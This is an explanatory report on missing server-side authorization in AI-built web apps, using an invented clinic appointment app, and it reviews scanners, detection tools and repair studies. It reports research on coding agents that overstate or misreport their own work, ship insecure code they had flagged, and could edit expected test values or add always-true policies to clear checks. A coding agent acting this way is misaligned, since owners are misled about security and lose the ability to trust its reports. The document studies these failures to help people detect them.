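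The developers' own policies are a poor standard for comparison, because the checkers rejected 55.7% of the Cedar policy statements, 52.7% of the Rego policies and 40.6% of the OpenFGA models. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the developer's rules were wrong. In a monitoring platform that Mostofa and colleagues examined closely, adding one small configuration file made the rejected policy valid again.

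In a trial on 12 Cedar projects, agreement fell from 91.9% with all the evidence to 47.7% without the documentation, a bigger drop than removing the code or the comments caused. Written rules apparently give a model information that the code lacks. However, some of the drop was inevitable because the tests came from the full evidence.

### Ten programs from one frozen table

The closest experiment to handing an agent the clinic's table is in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026), which argues that developers could maintain specifications and let agents regenerate the code. One of its two specifications describes a small authorization program with a nine-rule permission table. Two of the rules are:

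| Rule | Effect | Subject | Resource | Action | Network | Hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P6 | Allow | carol | report:payroll | read | corp | 9 to 17 |
| P7 | Deny | carol | report:payroll | read | public | any |

The specification also covers cases that the table alone leaves open. A request that matches no rule is refused, a deny rule overrides an allow rule, and a request with an unknown name or a missing field returns an error. One pair of rules conflicts deliberately to test that the deny rule wins. In Postgres, by contrast, any one ordinary policy can allow a request, so an agent that copied this table into Postgres policies would have to make the deny rules restrictive.

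GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the program ten times from the frozen text, in a low-level language that compilers use, without seeing its earlier attempts. All ten versions passed all the tests, which were 12 fixed cases, 8 invalid requests and 1,000 random ones.

This is good evidence that a current model can implement a small, complete table correctly, but ten successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The tests could also have missed a small mistake. The specification allows 2,592 valid requests, of which only 66 should succeed. If a version wrongly rejected carol's request at hour 17, which isn't among the specification's fixed cases, about two thirds of test runs would never have tried that request, assuming the random requests were spread evenly. With so few possible requests, a test could have tried all of them.

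The program is also much simpler than the clinic's app. It has no screens, login or database, and it accepts whatever name the request contains without checking it. A server still has to verify who is making the request, and every route has to check permissions with the program before acting. Di Santi says the result doesn't establish correctness beyond the tested cases.

### A table or a paragraph

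None of these three studies compares a table with prose. Di Santi gave every run the same specification, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy used sentences only, and Mostofa and colleagues used whatever the project contained.

If an agent does better with the clinic's table than with the sentence about the Delete button, the reason may be that the table states 16 decisions and the sentence states one. To separate the effect of format from the effect of content, the experiment would need a third request that states all 16 decisions in ordinary prose. If the agent did equally well with the prose and the table, the difference would be due to completeness, and the table would help mainly by showing the owner which cells she had left blank.

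A permission table could also do harm. In Deng and colleagues' replay experiment, detailed technical requests nearly doubled the rate at which old flaws returned. An agent that follows a permission table just as literally might protect `appointments` as specified but leave `messages` open because the permission table doesn't mention it. Researchers running this comparison should therefore include a database table that the permission table omits.

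### Who can fill in the table

The clinic's owner is the only person who can answer some of the 16 questions, such as whether patients may cancel online.

She is less likely to know which questions to ask. She may treat "patients" as one kind of caller unless somebody points out that the rules differ for the patient named in the appointment and for everyone else. She has never seen the database, so she doesn't know that the agent also created `profiles` and `staff`. Five such tables with the same callers and actions would give her 80 cells to fill in, and `status` would still not have a cell of its own.

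Rules that people write down are often incomplete too. Of the 485 access-control statements in Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's collection, 113 lacked a marked subject, action or resource. Their system rejected another 166 because it couldn't clearly identify one of the three. When a rule is rejected, its writer at least learns that something is missing, whereas a coding agent would probably guess the missing part.

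Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy chose Rego partly because they expect non-technical users to be able to read it and check the result. Their evaluation was automatic, so it didn't test that expectation. The clinic's owner would probably find it easier to check a grid of yeses and noes than the Rego rule above, and much easier than the SQL.

An agent can help by listing the tables and the kinds of caller, then asking the owner questions in the clinic's terms, such as "May a patient see who else is coming on Thursday?" Leaving the cells blank at first is safer, because a draft based on the existing code might record that any patient can read any appointment, as the server now allows, and an owner skimming 80 cells could easily approve it.

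### When the same model writes the policy and the tests

Many builders will ask one agent for both the policies and the tests. If the agent takes "patients may read appointments" to mean all appointments, it can write a policy that allows this and a test that expects it. The test then passes because it repeats the policy's mistake. Di Santi warns against letting a model grade its own work and recommends a check that runs the program and gives a fixed answer.

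This problem can occur even without a model. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's system adjusts its tests to fit the rule it has just written. Suppose the rule for reading appointments lacks its owner check, and a test expects the rule to refuse another patient who tries to read appointment 4127. The faulty rule allows the request, so the system treats the test as badly chosen and changes one detail that the rule does check, perhaps turning the patient into a visitor. The rule refuses the visitor and the test passes. The phrase check in step 6 would catch this omission if the sentence said "their own", but it would not catch a forgotten time limit. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate the tests from the policies for this reason.

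Using different models, as Mostofa and colleagues did, helps only with mistakes that the models don't share. In one photo-sharing app, the developers' policy let a single named user view an album. Both new policies let any logged-in user view it, and all 16 tests from the other two models were consistent with this. The album is called "DoePublicPhotos", so the developers may well have wanted wider access. But the user's name appeared only in the policy the system withheld, so the tests could not have caught the change if it was a mistake.

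The clinic's tests avoid the shared misunderstanding if their expected results come from the owner's table and the agent is not allowed to edit that table. An agent with permission to edit it could change a `false` to `true` to make a failed test pass. The agent can still write `send` and `tookEffect`, and a mistake there could make a forbidden request fail for the wrong reason. To check for this, the owner can have the tests run once against a copy of the app with row-level security switched off. Exactly nine should fail, and if fewer do, some of the tests are not working.

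## What assistants and platforms say about an app's security

The clinic's owner may never run those 16 tests. She is more likely to read the coding agent's summary of its work, glance at the result of the builder's security scan, and conclude that the appointment book is safe. Whether she is right depends on what the agent and the scan checked.

### Unfaithful work reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied such messages in SWE-chat, the collection of open-source developers' sessions that Baumann and colleagues used to compare commits. The paper calls a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or don't support it, so an unfaithful claim can still be true.

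They began with claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the agent's edits, commands and output, and were able to classify 339 of them:

| Fault in the claim | Claims | Share of the 339 |
|---|---|---|
| It overstated what the work achieved | 235 | 69.3% |
| It misreported something in the records, such as a count or the result of a check | 45 | 13.3% |
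| It gave an unproven cause or a wrong technical rule | 42 | 12.4% |
| It credited work or evidence to the wrong source, place or version | 28 | 8.3% |

Some claims had more than one fault, so the rows add up to more than 339.

Of the 235 overstated successes, 110 described work as complete when part of it was missing, 71 promised behaviour that failed under some condition, and 56 treated an edit or a partial check as proof that a feature worked. In one of the 56, an agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode and tested only the plugin's start-up code, using a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next try.

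The clinic's owner draws a conclusion about the server from the agent's change to the screen. In another case, an agent made nearly the reverse mistake when it raised a server's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The client still asked for 100 results in every request, which overrode the new default.

That user could discover the mistake by searching again. In the cases where Yang and colleagues could trace what followed, the median was three user messages and under six minutes of recorded agent time. The clinic's owner sees that the button is gone and has no reason to object, so a collection of challenged claims will contain few like the one she was given.

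In the second part of the study, Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by checking 435 work reports from randomly chosen sessions against the records, whether or not anybody had complained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and 100 of those reports had two or more.

This is better evidence of how common such claims are, but it doesn't mean that 37% of statements about security are wrong, because a report counts as unfaithful even if its error is the number of items on a to-do list. The sessions also come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and these developers may work differently from a clinic owner using Lovable.

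### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for any kind of disagreement in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed poorly supported cases, leaving 16,118. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work.

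In one session, a developer asked the agent to check a task item by item and confirm the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and cited a check it had run. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database lacked a column. A missing permission check does not produce an error like this.

In 27.6% of the misreporting cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction from the developer. For example, it reported a condition as met when it wasn't. "Only administrators" would be such a condition.

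Tang and colleagues also report that misreporting made up a growing share of the problems between February 2025 and April 2026, although the number of problems per user message fell. Some of the growth in share may reflect a change in which tools people used, because misreporting was more common in command-line tools than in code editors, and the number of command-line sessions grew over the period. The share also rose within each group, but not by a statistically significant amount.

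Only 3% of the problems with a visible resolution ended because the agent corrected itself unprompted. This figure probably understates how often agents catch their own mistakes, since the data exclude mistakes that an agent caught before the developer objected. The two studies are also not independent, because Yang and colleagues found their challenged claims among the cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreporting.

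### Reports on agents that build other agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on complaints. In its benchmark, a coding agent builds, extends or improves another AI agent to meet a written requirement. The researchers compared the coding agent's final reports with its records and test feedback. In 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones, the coding agent claimed to have completed something, but its records contradicted the claim.

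Nine of the 61 reports, or about 15%, falsely claimed that the work was complete. This is lower than Yang and colleagues' 37%, but it doesn't count other unsupported statements. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. If this pattern holds more widely, the clinic's owner can trust "I haven't protected the server yet" more than "everything is done".

In the tasks that extended an existing agent, in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered something, the product itself also reported results that its logs or stored data contradicted. The equivalent at the clinic would be an app that displays "Appointment cancelled" while the appointment is still in the database.

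### A true report about the wrong thing

None of these studies counts how often users are told that access is restricted when only the interface has changed. Such a claim could fit Yang and colleagues' categories, but none of the cases they describe concerns permissions.

The reports below are therefore invented. The owner has asked that only administrators see the Delete button. The agent has changed only the client, so the server still accepts a deletion from any logged-in user.

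| The agent's report | Is it true? | What the owner is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Only administrators can see the Delete button now." | Yes | Patients can't delete appointments |
| "Only administrators can delete appointments now." | No | Patients can't delete appointments |
| "I logged in as a patient and confirmed that patients can't delete appointments." | The login took place, but the conclusion is false | Patients can't delete appointments, and somebody has tested it |
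| "Patients no longer see the Delete button. The server still accepts deletions from any logged-in user." | Yes | She needs to ask for another change |

The first report describes what is visible, and the second describes what the server permits. A vaguer sentence, such as "Access is now restricted to administrators", could mean either. It is true only if "access" means opening a page rather than reaching the data.

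The owner draws the same wrong conclusion from each of the first three reports, but the reports need different remedies. Comparing the second and third with the agent's records can expose them, because the records contain no change to the server and no direct request. The same check would find nothing wrong with the first report, which is accurate. It misleads the owner only because they don't know that a button and a permission are separate.

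In *AgentSWE*, eleven newly built agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the two examples their builders could see, but averaged 9.9 on six hidden examples that tested more of the same written requirement. A builder that truthfully reported the first score could still mislead, because that score showed very little about whether the product met the requirement.

Yang and colleagues recommend that agents state what they checked, under which conditions, and what remains unverified. The last report in the table does this in words the clinic's owner can understand. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether such reports lead people to make better decisions. They also warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, since an agent could then leave out real progress to be safe.

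They also built a detector that compares a report with the agent's records, using GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on their categories. In a test on 409 reports, it flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and about 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct. A tool like this might well catch "Only administrators can delete appointments now" when the records show only an edit to one screen, but it probably wouldn't flag the accurate sentence about the button.

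### Risks that the agent recognised and left in place

In the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, old flaws returned in 434 of 1,680 runs. In 90 of those 434 runs (20.7%), the agent's records show that it explicitly acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix.

At the clinic, that might look like this:

```js
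// NOTE: before going live, check the caller's role here
app.delete("/api/appointments/:id", deleteAppointment);
```

The comment is accurate and would help a programmer who reviewed the file, but the clinic's owner doesn't open the file, so the comment doesn't help her. She is more likely to notice a recommendation in the agent's final message, provided it isn't far down a list of possible improvements.

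The 20.7% is a share of failed runs only, so it doesn't show how often agents go ahead after noticing a risk. Deng and colleagues didn't count the runs in which an agent noticed a risk and then fixed it. If there were 900 such runs, agents that noticed a risk went ahead only 9% of the time, but if there were ten, they went ahead 90% of the time. In the other 344 failed runs, the agent may have been aware of the risk without commenting on it.

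More security knowledge wouldn't have prevented some of these flaws, because the agent had already identified the risk in those 90 runs. Deng and colleagues therefore propose that an unresolved risk should stop the agent from finishing, rather than just being noted in a comment.

### A policy that exists and a policy that works

Platforms also run their own checks. Lovable added a security scan in version 2.0, released in April 2025. Palmer objected that the scan checked only whether a table had a row-level security policy, not whether the policy was right for the app. He thought this gave people "a false sense of security".

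If the clinic's coding agent opens `appointments` to everyone with an always-true policy, the table still passes the kind of scan Palmer describes, because it has a policy.

A slightly better scan could search for conditions that consist of the word `true`. This is how both scans would judge four versions of the table:

| Policy for reading appointments | Is there a policy? | Is the condition just `true`? | Can a stranger read the table? |
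|---|---|---|---|
| None, with row-level security off | No | No | Yes |
| `using (true)` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `using (id is not null)` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `using (patient_id = (select auth.uid()))` | Yes | No | No |

Both scans miss the third policy. Its condition looks like a test but is always true, because every appointment has an ID. The second scan also wrongly flags public tables, such as the clinic's opening hours, because it has no information about who should see them.

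A check that only tests whether a policy exists can lead to bad policies, because the quickest way for an agent to clear the warning without breaking any screen is to add a policy that is always true.

Palmer worked for a competitor, but Lovable has conceded much of his point. In 2025, Lovable's *Secure vibe coding* said that its scan used Supabase's Security Advisor and that incorrect database setups sometimes went undetected. Palmer's other evidence is less clear, because he reports getting into Linkable again a month after the scan's release but doesn't say whether anyone had run the scan on that site or what it had found.

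### What the scans check now

Supabase's automatic checks for disabled row-level security and missing policies are worth having, since they catch two common mistakes cheaply.

To find the mistakes that get past them, Lovable added an AI reviewer that reads the whole app. Lovable says the reviewer understands how the particular app should work and identifies where security might be missing. It can learn some of this from the client code. If the clinic's code shows the Delete button only to administrators, a reviewer can infer that only administrators should delete appointments and look for the matching rule on the server. But it can't infer a rule that appears nowhere in the project. If the owner never mentioned that patients mustn't read each other's appointments, and the client displays all of them, nothing in the code indicates a mistake.

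Lovable now gathers the results of its security checks in one place. Lovable's *Security view* lists misconfigured database access, insecure code patterns and vulnerable dependencies (outside code that the app relies on) among the problems it helps to find. Lovable distinguishes automatic checks from advanced ones. One button runs all the checks that are out of date for the latest version of the app, so a result applies to a particular version and can become outdated when the agent next edits the app.

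The owner can also ask about security in the project chat. Lovable then checks the database and any public tools, replies with what it found, and starts the advanced checks in the background. An owner who asks "Is my app secure?" could easily take that first reply as final, although the advanced checks may still be running.

A setting also prevents anyone from publishing an app while critical findings are unresolved. This is close to the block Deng and colleagues ask for, and stronger than a warning because the owner can't simply ignore it. The setting is on by default in new Enterprise workspaces, but a clinic owner working alone probably doesn't have one. The block also works only if the scan finds the flaw and rates it critical.

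Lovable describes two levels of checking for people who work alone. A basic scan runs every time they publish, and Lovable fixes what it can. Lovable advises them to run a deep scan themselves when they are about to launch or start handling user data, because it catches things that the automatic checks can't. The clinic handles patient data from its first real booking, so by Lovable's advice the basic scan isn't enough, and the owner has to know to start the deep scan herself.

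Lovable's scanner also records how people respond to its findings, and both the scanner and the coding agent take dismissals into account later. Lovable says this reduced ignored findings by about 20% in its tests and made scans more accurate. Ignored findings could have dropped because the findings became more relevant or because the scanner stopped repeating the ones people had dismissed. An owner who dismisses a warning about `appointments` because she doesn't understand it may not see it again.

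Replit's *Agent security scans* describes a review of the whole codebase, available to paying customers. The Security Agent first maps the app's routes, APIs and data flows and builds a threat model, which describes what an attacker might try. It then runs code scanners, including Semgrep, evaluates their findings in the context of the app, and writes a report. A deep audit of a larger project can take up to 15 minutes.

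Mapping the routes is the right place to start, because the clinic's flaw is a route without an authorization check. But Semgrep did badly on such flaws in Duarte and colleagues' test, so finding them depends mostly on the model. None of the steps Replit lists is a direct-request test.

Lovable also generates a Trust center, a public page that shows an app's customers and security reviewers facts Lovable has observed about the app. True statements can then mislead people who have even less chance of checking them. For example, the page could accurately state that row-level security was on for every table even if the appointments table had an always-true policy. A patient would reasonably take that to mean that strangers couldn't read his appointments.

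### How much a clean scan tells the owner

A clean result lowers the chance that the app has the flaw, by an amount that depends on the share of flawed apps the scan catches. Suppose 30 of 100 apps like the clinic's have an open table, and a scan finds 18 of them without flagging any sound app. Of the 82 apps with a clean result, 12 still have an open table. A clean result therefore cuts the owner's risk from 30% to about 15%, which is still much higher than "no issues found" suggests.

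Now suppose that all 30 open tables have always-true policies and that the scan checks only whether a policy exists. All 100 apps get a clean result, so the owner's risk is still 30%, but she probably feels safer and may be less inclined to pay for a proper review. These numbers are invented, and an owner would need the real ones to work out what a clean result means for her own app.

### The dispute over CVE-2025-48757

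In a catalogue entry published in May 2025, Palmer's side blamed Lovable for insufficient row-level security policies in the sites it generated. The entry rates the vulnerability as critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and the catalogue marks it as "disputed".

As recorded in the entry, Lovable disputes who is responsible for the vulnerability, but not the technical claim that strangers could read and write the tables of generated sites. It objects that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app.

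Lovable took a similar position in May 2026, when RedAccess reported thousands of exposed apps. According to Futurism, the company told WIRED that it gives people the tools to build securely, but "how an app is configured is ultimately the creator's ...". According to Axios, Replit pointed out that users can choose whether their apps are public, and Base44, which belongs to Wix, said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose.

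Lovable and Base44 also complained to Axios that RedAccess hadn't given them the addresses of the apps. This is a fair objection to how RedAccess reported its findings, since a company can't investigate an app it can't identify, but it doesn't affect who should have prevented the exposure.

The argument from choice is reasonable for many of the apps that RedAccess found, because an owner can understand and test a switch between "public" and "private". It fits the clinic's flaw badly, since the clinic's owner didn't choose an always-true policy over an owner check. The agent wrote the policy, no screen displayed it, and the app behaved as she had asked.

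### Can the owner judge a warning?

According to Deng and colleagues, the agent does most of the design and programming, but many agents leave security review and maintenance to a user who may not have the skills for either. In one audited app, the agent exported the database into backup files and relied on the user to keep them out of the public project. The user published the files, which contained email addresses and scrambled passwords.

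Palmer makes a similar argument about Lovable. He wanted secure settings by default and objected to platforms that leave security entirely to their users or blame them when it is missing. His own employer pointed to its users' choices a year later, but Lovable's advertising supports his case. Lovable tells people working alone that they don't "need to know what RLS policies are", and someone who believes this can't tell whether a policy is right or whether a warning about one matters. Futurism makes the same objection to companies that say anyone can create software by describing it.

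However, the clinic's owner must still decide whether patients may cancel online, whatever the platform's defaults. A platform that closed every table until somebody wrote a correct policy would also break many apps whose data is meant to be public. Deng and colleagues themselves advise users to take security warnings seriously and to treat generated apps as prototypes.

The clinic's owner can reasonably be held responsible for deciding who may delete an appointment, since that is a decision about the clinic. Whether a line of SQL enforces her decision is a technical question, and a company that tells her she needn't understand such code should take much more of the responsibility for it.

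The wording of a warning determines which of the two decisions she has to make. These are two invented warnings about the same policy:

| Warning | What the owner needs to know |
|---|---|
| "Permissive policy on `public.appointments` for role `anon`." | What a policy is, what `anon` means, and whether "permissive" is bad |
| "Anyone on the internet can read the names and appointment times of all your patients. Is that what you want?" | Whether patients' appointments are private |

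She can answer the second question at once. The argument that non-programmers can't judge security warnings is therefore convincing for technical warnings, but not for all warnings. Neither Palmer nor Deng and colleagues tested how well builders understand either kind. The second warning is also harder to produce, because the platform has to determine what a stranger's request would return and identify the result as information about patients.

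## Tools that find and repair missing server checks

A platform can warn the clinic's owner that strangers can read her appointments only if some tool notices that a check is missing. Tools have long been better at finding injection, a flaw in which text from a user becomes part of a command. Suppose the front desk's search box runs this line on the server:

```js
db.query("SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE name = '" + req.query.name + "'");
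```

When an app joins request text into a SQL query, someone can change the query by typing a quotation mark followed by SQL. This is a mistake in any app, so a programmer can write one rule against it, and a scanner can apply that rule to every project in a given language.

The line that deletes an appointment gives a scanner nothing to match:

```js
await db.appointments.delete(req.params.id);
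```

This code is well formed. It is flawed only if the owner wants to restrict deletion and no other code does so, whether earlier in the function, in a shared check that runs before it, or in the database. A tool has to work out what the owner intended and then search the whole server for code that enforces it. In the test by Duarte and colleagues, Semgrep missed all 30 published flaws but reported 6,398 other problems in the same projects, only 66 of which were in the right place.

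### Reading the server code one route at a time

ABSENTIA, the tool that Duarte and colleagues built, directs language-model agents through an app's source code without running it. One agent works out which framework, database library and login system the app uses, and how it decides who may see which records. Two more agents write search patterns for the app's routes, queries and permission checks, and an ordinary program uses the patterns to build a map of the server. An agent then examines each route on the map:

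1. It lists what the route should guarantee, such as "only administrators may delete appointments".
2. It looks for the code that enforces each guarantee.
3. It tries to describe a request that the server would accept although the guarantee forbids it, such as a deletion of appointment 4127 with a patient's token.

If the agent can describe such a request, it reports the route. The first step is the hardest for an app like the clinic's, because the agent starts from the server function and follows the calls that function makes. It may never open the client file where the condition on the Delete button shows the owner's rule.

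The researchers compared the full method with two simpler ones, all using the same model, MiniMax-2.5:

| Method | Flaws found, of 30 | Average reports per flawed version | Reports that an LLM verifier confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent audits the whole project as it likes | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| An agent examines each route separately | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| ABSENTIA, with all three steps | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

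Nearly all of the improvement came from making the model check every route. The projects had a median of 220 routes. The unguided agent could take 200 turns but stopped after 59 on average, usually because it considered the job finished. A builder who asks a coding agent to "check my app for security problems" may likewise get a short list of mostly real problems that misses most of the others.

A tool is less useful if it keeps reporting a flaw after the flaw is fixed. ABSENTIA found 17 of the 30 flaws without also flagging the fixed version. Of the 11 it missed altogether, three were on routes missing from the map, and the other eight were on routes that an agent read without detecting the flaw.

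The 51% confirmation rate is probably a little too high. One of the researchers, who works in security, reviewed a sample without seeing the verifier's answers and confirmed 42% of ABSENTIA's findings, compared with the verifier's 50%. At the 42% rate, someone who reads all 77 reports would dismiss about 45.

Results also vary between runs. The researchers ran the eight smallest test cases five times each, and a single run found 68% of the flaws on average. 75% of the flaws were found in at least one of the five runs, and 50% were found in all five. A full run cost a median of $44, or about $0.20 a route, so a run on a small clinic's app might cost a few dollars.

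### Checks that only look right

A model that reads every route can still accept a bad check. Suppose the clinic's server lets patients change their own appointments like this:

```js
app.patch("/api/appointments/:id", async (req, res) => {
  const caller = await authenticate(req);
  if (!caller) return res.sendStatus(401);
  const appt = { id: req.params.id, patientId: caller.id };
  if (!mayChange(caller, appt)) return res.sendStatus(403);
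  await db.appointments.update(req.params.id, req.body);
  res.sendStatus(204);
});
```

The code builds a description of the appointment that contains the caller's own ID, instead of fetching the stored appointment. The function `mayChange` may correctly test whether an appointment belongs to the caller, but with this description the test passes for every patient and every appointment.

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, found this mistake in a popular business-intelligence platform, where any logged-in user who knew the ID of another person's access token could delete the token. A language model reported no flaws when they showed it the code and asked for authorization flaws, but it pointed to the faulty check when they asked whether the deletion was restricted.

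The tool FLINT uses a language model to list the records that a route reads or changes and to quote the lines that appear to restrict the caller. The model doesn't decide whether the route is safe. A separate program, which contains no language model, independently determines which check covers which record. It traces every value in a quoted check to its origin, which can be the logged-in caller, the request, a stored record or a constant. It also tests whether a failed check stops the request on every path that leads to the record.

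In the clinic's function, `patientId` comes from the caller and not from the stored appointment, so the program rejects the check and reports the update. The model can quote other lines as evidence that the route is guarded, but those have to pass the same tests. When the researchers gave the program 2,926 false claims about checks, it never marked as safe an access that they knew to be unguarded. However, the program doesn't test accesses that the model leaves off its list, so it can miss unguarded ones.

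The researchers tested FLINT on 69 published flaws and their fixes. The language-model methods in this table all used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the percentages are averages over 35 projects:

| Method | Flawed versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| The model alone, given the same code as FLINT | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
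| Codex CLI, a coding agent | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |

FLINT found far more flaws than the same model without the checking program, but the two ordinary coding agents did better than FLINT. It did worse than them mainly on repaired code, where it often couldn't verify the new check. On a separate set of 41 flaws, FLINT correctly located 28, compared with 21 for Claude Code and 23 for Codex. However, the researchers found those flaws in their own search, so that set may favour their tool.

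Claude Code scored 92% in the FLINT comparison, where each agent was told which route to examine, whereas ABSENTIA's unguided agent had to choose where to look and found three of 30 flaws. The models and the flaws also differed, but both results make sense if agents judge a single route fairly well but search a whole app badly. The clinic's owner could ask her agent to list every route and table first, and then to check them one by one.

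FLINT also found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source apps. The researchers confirmed each with a working attack on a local copy, so this is strong evidence that established projects have such flaws too. Only 40 of the 112 involved no check at all, and another 41 involved a check on the wrong record.

A small team would struggle to use FLINT's full output. On five whole apps, the tool reported a definite problem in 49% of 786 routes. The researchers read the 24 findings in one of its highest-confidence groups and judged eight real or plausible.

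### Replaying an administrator's requests as a patient

*BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) takes the other approach and sends requests to running apps. It is a fuzzer, a program that tries many altered inputs. It first logs in under each role, clicks through the pages, fills in the forms and records every request the browser sends.

In the clinic example, the deletion request would appear in the administrator's recording but not in the patient's, so BACFuzz would send it again with the patient's login. For requests that both roles can make, such as opening an appointment, it swaps in identifiers that the user's own pages don't contain. A language model picks out which values in a request refer to records, so the tool spends less time altering irrelevant values such as phone numbers.

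BACFuzz infers what the owner intended from the interface. This suits client-side-only authorization well, because if patients can't see a button, the server should probably refuse them the action behind it. But BACFuzz could raise a false alarm at the clinic that lets patients cancel through an emailed link, and it would treat an action as permitted if the client showed it to everyone by mistake.

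The tool also has to recognise a violation that produces no error. Replies from the server are unreliable evidence. One WordPress plugin reported success even when the record number didn't exist and nothing had changed. BACFuzz instead records the SQL that the server sends to its database. If the patient's forbidden request leads to this query, the server has probably carried it out:

```sql
DELETE FROM appointments WHERE id = 4127;
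```

A matching number could be a coincidence, so the tool repeats the attempt with other values before it reports a flaw.

In a test on PHP apps, BACFuzz detected 16 of 17 known flaws. It missed one in PrestaShop, an online-shop system, because the server converted a module's name to a number before querying the database, and the tool was looking for the name. It also reported 26 new flaws. The researchers judged these to be real, but the apps' developers had not yet confirmed them when the paper appeared.

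The method needs an account for every role and a server that the tester can modify to record its queries. It also can't confirm that a patient has read somebody else's data, because it looks only for queries that change data. This gap is serious because 82 of the 112 new flaws FLINT found let people read data.

### Repairing a flaw once someone has found it

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, tested how well models fix 46 published flaws in six open-source apps. Their test set, BAC-Bench, has the same name as Duarte and colleagues' set of 30 flaws, but the sets and tasks are different.

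Each model received a description of the flaw and the steps to exploit it. A repair counted as successful only if the repaired app blocked the attack and still let authorized users do their work. In the clinic's permission table, this means testing the "No" cell that the attack violated and the "Yes" cells that a bad repair might break.

| What the model could do | Average of eight models | Claude Opus 4.8 |
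|---|---|---|
| Reply once, having seen the files that the official fix changed | 37.68% | 30.43% |
| Also try again if its patch (a file of edits) doesn't apply | 51.18% | 56.52% |
| Also browse the project and request files | 66.03% | 75.36% |

The 37.68% understates how well the models handled authorization, because more than a third of the patches in that setting had formatting errors, such as a wrong line count, and never reached the tests. Once the models could see the error message and explore the project, they performed nearly as well as full coding agents. Claude Code, running on the same Opus 4.8, repaired 78.99%, and Codex repaired 76.81%.

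Liu and colleagues then examined the patches that applied properly but failed a test. The most common fault was a wrong access rule, such as one that shut out an administrator or gave access to the wrong group. They conclude that the main difficulty is working out the policy the app's owner intended and implementing it reliably. A written permission table would supply that policy, but they did not test whether one helps.

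Of the 810 patches that failed the tests, 588 left the attack possible while the app's ordinary functions kept working. The clinic's owner couldn't tell such a patch from a good one by using the app.

Human repairs also failed. Five of the 46 official patches did not pass both tests. One was for OpenEMR, a system for medical practices, where a patient could reach another patient's appointment by changing its number in the request. The official fix fetched the patient's own appointments and looked for the requested one among them, roughly like this:

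```php
$position = array_search($eid, $myAppointmentIds);
if (!$position) { exit("error"); }
```

The fix stopped the attack but could also refuse a patient the first appointment on his own list, because PHP counts positions from 0 and `!$position` treats 0 as "not found". OpenEMR corrected this almost two years later. A patch from Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided the problem by looking up the appointment's owner in the database and comparing that owner with the caller.

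These results show how well models repair a flaw that someone has already found and described. An owner who doesn't know about the flaw can't describe it to her agent.

### Apps with no server functions to read

The four studies mostly tested established open-source projects. Some of these may contain AI-written code, but no study chose its apps because AI had built them. The clinic's app is probably much smaller than most of them, so it would take less work to cover. It may also have fewer existing checks from which a tool could infer the owner's rules.

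The studies don't report separate results for apps whose client queries a hosted database directly, and their methods fit that design poorly. If the clinic uses Supabase without its own server functions, ABSENTIA has no delete function to map. The authorization rule belongs in an SQL policy, which may not be in the project's files, and FLINT's checking program reads only Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python.

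BACFuzz's evidence would be misleading here. When a patient asks to delete appointment 4127, Supabase's API sends Postgres a delete query containing that number, even if a row-level security policy then hides the row and prevents the deletion. The number's presence in the query therefore doesn't show that the patient was allowed to delete the appointment. A version of BACFuzz for this design would have to check whether the row was deleted.

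Wiz describes a simpler scanner that does suit this design. It gets a list of tables from the API, uses the public key to request up to five rows from each, and searches the responses for field names such as "email", "phone" and "token". The scanner needs no source code and could catch an open `appointments` table even if no page requests it before login. But it tests only what a visitor can read, and Wiz gives no figures for its accuracy.

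### Refusing requests until somebody writes a rule

Prevention can start earlier, with a server that refuses every request until somebody permits it. Wiz recommends this for row-level security: begin by denying all access, then add tested rules that let particular users reach the data they need. A programmer can build the same default into hand-written server functions:

```js
function addRoute(method, path, mayDo, handler) {
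  if (!mayDo || !handler)   // a forgotten rule leaves one argument missing
    throw new Error(`No access rule for ${method} ${path}`);
  app[method](path, async (req, res) => {
    const caller = await authenticate(req);
    if (!(await mayDo(caller, req))) return res.sendStatus(403);
    return handler(req, res);
  });
}

addRoute("delete", "/api/appointments/:id",
  caller => caller?.role === "administrator",
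  deleteAppointment);
```

If a coding agent adds a route this way and forgets the rule, the app exits with an error at startup. Even someone who tests only by clicking through the app will notice that. The agent could bypass the protection by calling `app.delete` directly, so the project also needs an automatic check that every route goes through `addRoute`.

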